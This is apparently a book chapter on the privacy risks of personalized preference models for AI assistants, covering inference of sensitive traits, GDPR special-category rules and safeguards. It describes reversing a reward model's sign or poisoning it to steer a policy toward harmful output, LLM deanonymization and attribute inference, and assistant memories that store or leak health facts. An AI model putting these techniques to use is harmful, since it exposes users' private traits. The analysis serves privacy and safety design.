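A thief who copies the company's database gets Daniel's choices, his user ID and probably an email address that ties the ID to his name. Publishing them would embarrass him, but other users have more to lose. In a country that punishes homosexuality or blasphemy, the police might demand the records as evidence that a user likes gay erotica or jokes about religion. An employer in a dispute with a worker could ask a court to order the company to hand over the worker's records. Zaman and Garimella (2026),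 in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, note that companies already retain chat logs under court order and prepare them for advertising. A court order can therefore override a promise to delete records after a month.

A personalized preference model is useful to advertisers even if no data leaks, because it predicts which of several messages a person would like best. The choices of the woman recovering from an eating disorder show which kinds of praise for self-denial appeal to her. A company could use her score to rank advertisements for diet products. The assistant would then refuse to praise her for skipping meals while the advertisement beside its reply praised her for it. The designer has to extend the serving limit to advertising or forbid advertisers to use the score.

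Someone who obtains the preference model can use it to steer a different system. They could pair Daniel's weights with a policy that has no limits and keep whichever draft scores highest. A developer might do something similar by accident if they reuse an old preference model without knowing what it was trained on. Puri and Prakash point out that developers use reward models to train most modern language models, yet researchers study reward models' failures far less than those of the resulting policies. They also found that the 1,000 harmful comparisons reversed a reward model's preferences more completely than they changed the language model it was built on.

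### A reversed sign

In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a model to produce what its raters liked least. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the mistake. The researchers were training a language model to continue a piece of text in a positive tone, and had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit continuations. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Such a bug would usually produce gibberish, but this one also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the policy still stayed close to natural language. With the notation used earlier, the intended and actual results were

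$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r/\beta} \;\;\text{(intended)}, \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{-r/\beta} \;\;\text{(after the bug)}$$

The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line.

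A low score identifies objectionable content as precisely as a high one does. For example, the shared model scores a cruel joke 2.2 below a kind one because only one person in ten prefers it. With $\beta$ at 1, training on this score makes the cruel joke about nine times rarer relative to the kind one, and training on the reversed score makes it about nine times more common. Excluding a taste badly can increase the danger. When the designer deleted only the comparisons that the insults won, Ruth's weight on offense fell to about −2.3. Reversing the sign of that weight gives a model that favors insults ten to one, while Ruth favored them three to one.

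Deleting every comparison that contains an insult leaves her own weight on insults at 0, so reversing it changes nothing. But the part of the model that all users share will usually contain other people's dislike of insults, which anyone can reverse. A shared safety score can be reversed too, because it has to recognize harmful replies in order to block them. The danger of reuse is therefore a good reason to guard preference models and test what a newly trained policy writes, but a weak reason to exclude one user's offensive taste, because the model can steer another system toward such content without it. The personal record adds a link to a particular person.

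### What ordinary choices reveal

Removing the offensive comparisons doesn't remove that link completely, because ordinary choices also reveal sensitive facts. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel reduced a table of 55,000 Facebook Likes to 100 numbers per person and predicted people's characteristics from them. A user embedding condenses many small choices in much the same way. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey, lists religion and political views among the facts researchers have predicted from Likes.

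Such predictions are often a poor basis for judging an individual. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income, so the predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in income. An advertiser with millions of users can still profit from predictions this weak.

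Language models have made it cheaper to infer personal details from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex. The best results were about 85% accurate on the first guess, at a hundredth of the cost of human labelers. GPT-4 guessed that one commenter was in Melbourne from a complaint about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", a maneuver drivers make there. Commercial anonymization tools didn't prevent such guesses, because they left the slang and context in place.

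Zaman and Garimella tested the same idea on ChatGPT conversations. They collected the complete histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and asked a language model to infer three facts about each person from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Country was probably the easiest partly because many Brazilians write in Portuguese.

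The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, misclassified half the women as men, and failed to identify anyone aged 45 or over. A stored inference can therefore harm people if it is wrong. A comedian who tests racist jokes to parody them may get the same profile as someone who enjoys them.

An outsider who knows the tastes of a few hundred users, perhaps from a survey, can also infer other users' tastes from their embeddings alone. He trains a classifier on the embeddings of the users whose tastes he knows, then applies it to everybody else's. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a study of recommender systems, cites earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings after only a small group had disclosed their gender, as well as evidence that user embeddings reveal private attributes.

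Someone who has a record of which replies a user preferred can use a language model to describe the user's tastes in words. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) presents a method in which a model reads a prompt and two replies, then describes a user who would prefer the chosen one. The method targets broad traits such as interests and avoids protected attributes such as race, to limit stereotyping, but someone else could easily leave out that precaution.

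Replacing names with codes protects users less than it used to. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and had an AI agent search the web to identify them. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of its identifications were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most. Matching one person's accounts across different Reddit film communities was much harder. When Lermen and colleagues required 99% of the proposed matches to be correct, their method found 2.8% of the true matches.

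Preference data falls between those cases. Daniel's prompts mention his brother's wedding and Ruth's contain her stories, so the text may identify them even if the weights don't. Pseudonyms like those PRISM used, with participants' consent, therefore protect people less now than when its researchers collected the data.

### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including an embedding stored under a user ID. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. For a consumer assistant, the most realistic exception is the user's explicit consent.

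The EU Court of Justice decided in August 2022 that special-category data includes facts that someone can deduce from other data. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required recipients of public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. Although a partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* notes that readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, so the Court treated publication as processing special-category data. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a company needs a lawful basis to process such data under both Article 6 of the GDPR, which applies to all personal data, and Article 9.

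In a later case about Meta, C-252/21, the Court applied Article 9 to a social network that collects data on its users' visits to websites on sensitive subjects and links it to their accounts (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-252/21*). The Court also reasoned that it makes no difference whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. The developer of an assistant seems to be in a similar position if it links a man's choices of gay fiction to his account.

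| Taste in the record | What someone could deduce | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Nothing on the Article 9 list | Ordinary personal data |
| Jokes about one's own cancer | Health | Special category |
| Explicit fiction about gay men | Sexual orientation | Special category |
| Racist jokes | Perhaps political opinions | Arguable |
| Praise for skipping meals | Health | Special category |

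The table doesn't follow the ranking by harm. A taste for explicit fiction about gay men is harmless, but the company needs one of the strongest legal justifications to store it.

These rulings concerned names and browsing records, and a court could treat an embedding differently. A company might argue that a reader can easily deduce something from a partner's name but nothing from a hundred numbers. The argument is weak when the company also holds the preference model, because it can run pairs of replies through the model under that user's ID and infer the user's taste from the output. It is stronger for someone who holds only the numbers.

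A company can't ask for explicit consent to record a taste if it doesn't know that its embeddings reveal it. A general agreement to "personalization" may well be too vague. A designer who wants to rely on consent should name the categories, test whether the embeddings reveal them, and drop users' data in any category they haven't accepted.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data that 80 ChatGPT users obtained through this right and donated. The data included 2,050 "memories", short notes that ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations. Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of them. GPT-4o classified 7% of the memories as special-category data, and 35% of the participants had health information in theirs, although OpenAI's policy is not to save such information unless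 the user asks. The classification is approximate, since it matched human annotators' labels 74% of the time.

The participants could at least read these memories, because ChatGPT writes them in sentences. Ruth could learn nothing from a copy of her embedding. The company could instead run the model on a fixed set of reply pairs and report its predictions, for example that she would choose an insulting comment over a neutral one 75% of the time. She could then dispute them. But a thief could also understand the report, so the company should generate it on request and not keep it.

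Article 17 lets people have their data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent. Deleting Ruth's comparisons and weights is simple, but if her choices also trained the functions that all users share, some trace of them remains there, and removing it may require retraining. Freezing the shared functions, suggested earlier to stop her taste from spreading, also makes erasure much easier, because everything learned from her insult comparisons is then in her own weights.

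### Safeguards and what they leave exposed

The simplest safeguard is to ask users for their preferences in a setting instead of inferring them. If Ruth switches on "harsh comments", she knows what the company holds, has agreed to it and can reverse her choice. PRISM's returning participants found personalization more acceptable when it relied on what they had deliberately told a system. But settings cover only the categories a designer thought to offer, and a setting that reads "jokes about suicide: on" is easier for an intruder to understand than a list of weights.

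Storing data on users' devices keeps it out of one large database, but published designs may still send information about users' tastes to the company. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares only the results. Raw comparisons never leave the device, but the server collects a numerical summary of each user's preferences, sorts users into clusters, and trains the policy on those summaries. In the paper's experiments, the method separated people who favored helpful replies from people who favored harmless ones, which is close to revealing the taste a user might want to hide.

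A stricter design would keep the weights on Daniel's phone too. The server would filter several drafts and send the permitted ones, and the phone would choose among them. The server would still see his prompts, and if the phone reported which draft it chose, the company could rebuild his profile. The company also couldn't run the safety tests that the model needs under his ID.

Deleting records quickly limits how much a thief can steal at once. But this offers little protection if the company deletes the comparisons after a month and keeps the weights, because Ruth's weight of 1.10 predicts her choices just as well without the records behind it. To prevent this, the company would have to recompute the weights from recent data only. Even then, a small sample may reveal a lot. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, the first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal about gender and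 country.

Letting people view and delete their profiles helps those who check them. ChatGPT offers this for its memories, but users can't easily predict what it will save. In tests for *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT stored nothing when researchers repeated a test persona's statements up to ten times. When they answered its questions in an ordinary conversation about abortion, it saved the persona's views after eight prompts.

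A company can also instruct its assistant to be discreet, but the assistant's messages can still reveal sensitive facts. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants memories that implied a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, then asked them to handle routine messages to third parties. A separate language model read only the reply and guessed the fact. With a privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the fact in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet the separate model's top three guesses included it in 16% to 25% of cases, after subtracting the rate at which it guessed the same fact from replies written without those memories. For example, a request for a hotel refrigerator to store medical supplies was enough to suggest diabetes.

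The study didn't cover offensive tastes, but a stored liking for mockery could similarly make the tone of an email to a colleague slightly sharper. An assistant writing to third parties should work without the user's taste profile instead of relying on an instruction to conceal it.

### Can the record protect the user?

A defender of faithful representation can reply that deleting the record can also harm users. If the woman recovering from an eating disorder starts choosing praise for starvation more often, a system with a record could detect the change and respond. There is some evidence that activity records can identify people in difficulty. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* found that these records predicted tendencies toward problematic social media use moderately well, and concluded that detecting users at risk was feasible.

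A moderately accurate detector produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are getting worse, and a detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 70 people correctly and 495 incorrectly, so about seven in eight warnings are mistaken. That error rate is tolerable if a warning only makes the assistant gentler and more ready to suggest help. Contacting an employer or an insurer based on such a warning would be indefensible, and contacting even a relative would be risky.

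A preference model is also badly suited to noticing a user's decline, because its weights add up her choices without regard to when she made them. Ten choices in one week and ten spread over a year can produce the same weight. A separate counter of recent choices in a few dangerous categories would work better, and the company could update it before deleting the comparisons from the training data. The company could therefore protect users while keeping harmful preferences out of the preference model.

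The counter would itself be health data, and a dishonest company could sell it as a list of vulnerable customers. It should run only if the user turns it on, and should preferably be stored on her own device, with entries that expire after a few weeks. Some of the people at greatest risk would leave it off. The system would then have to rely on signs of distress in their current conversation, and would miss any worsening that shows only over several weeks.
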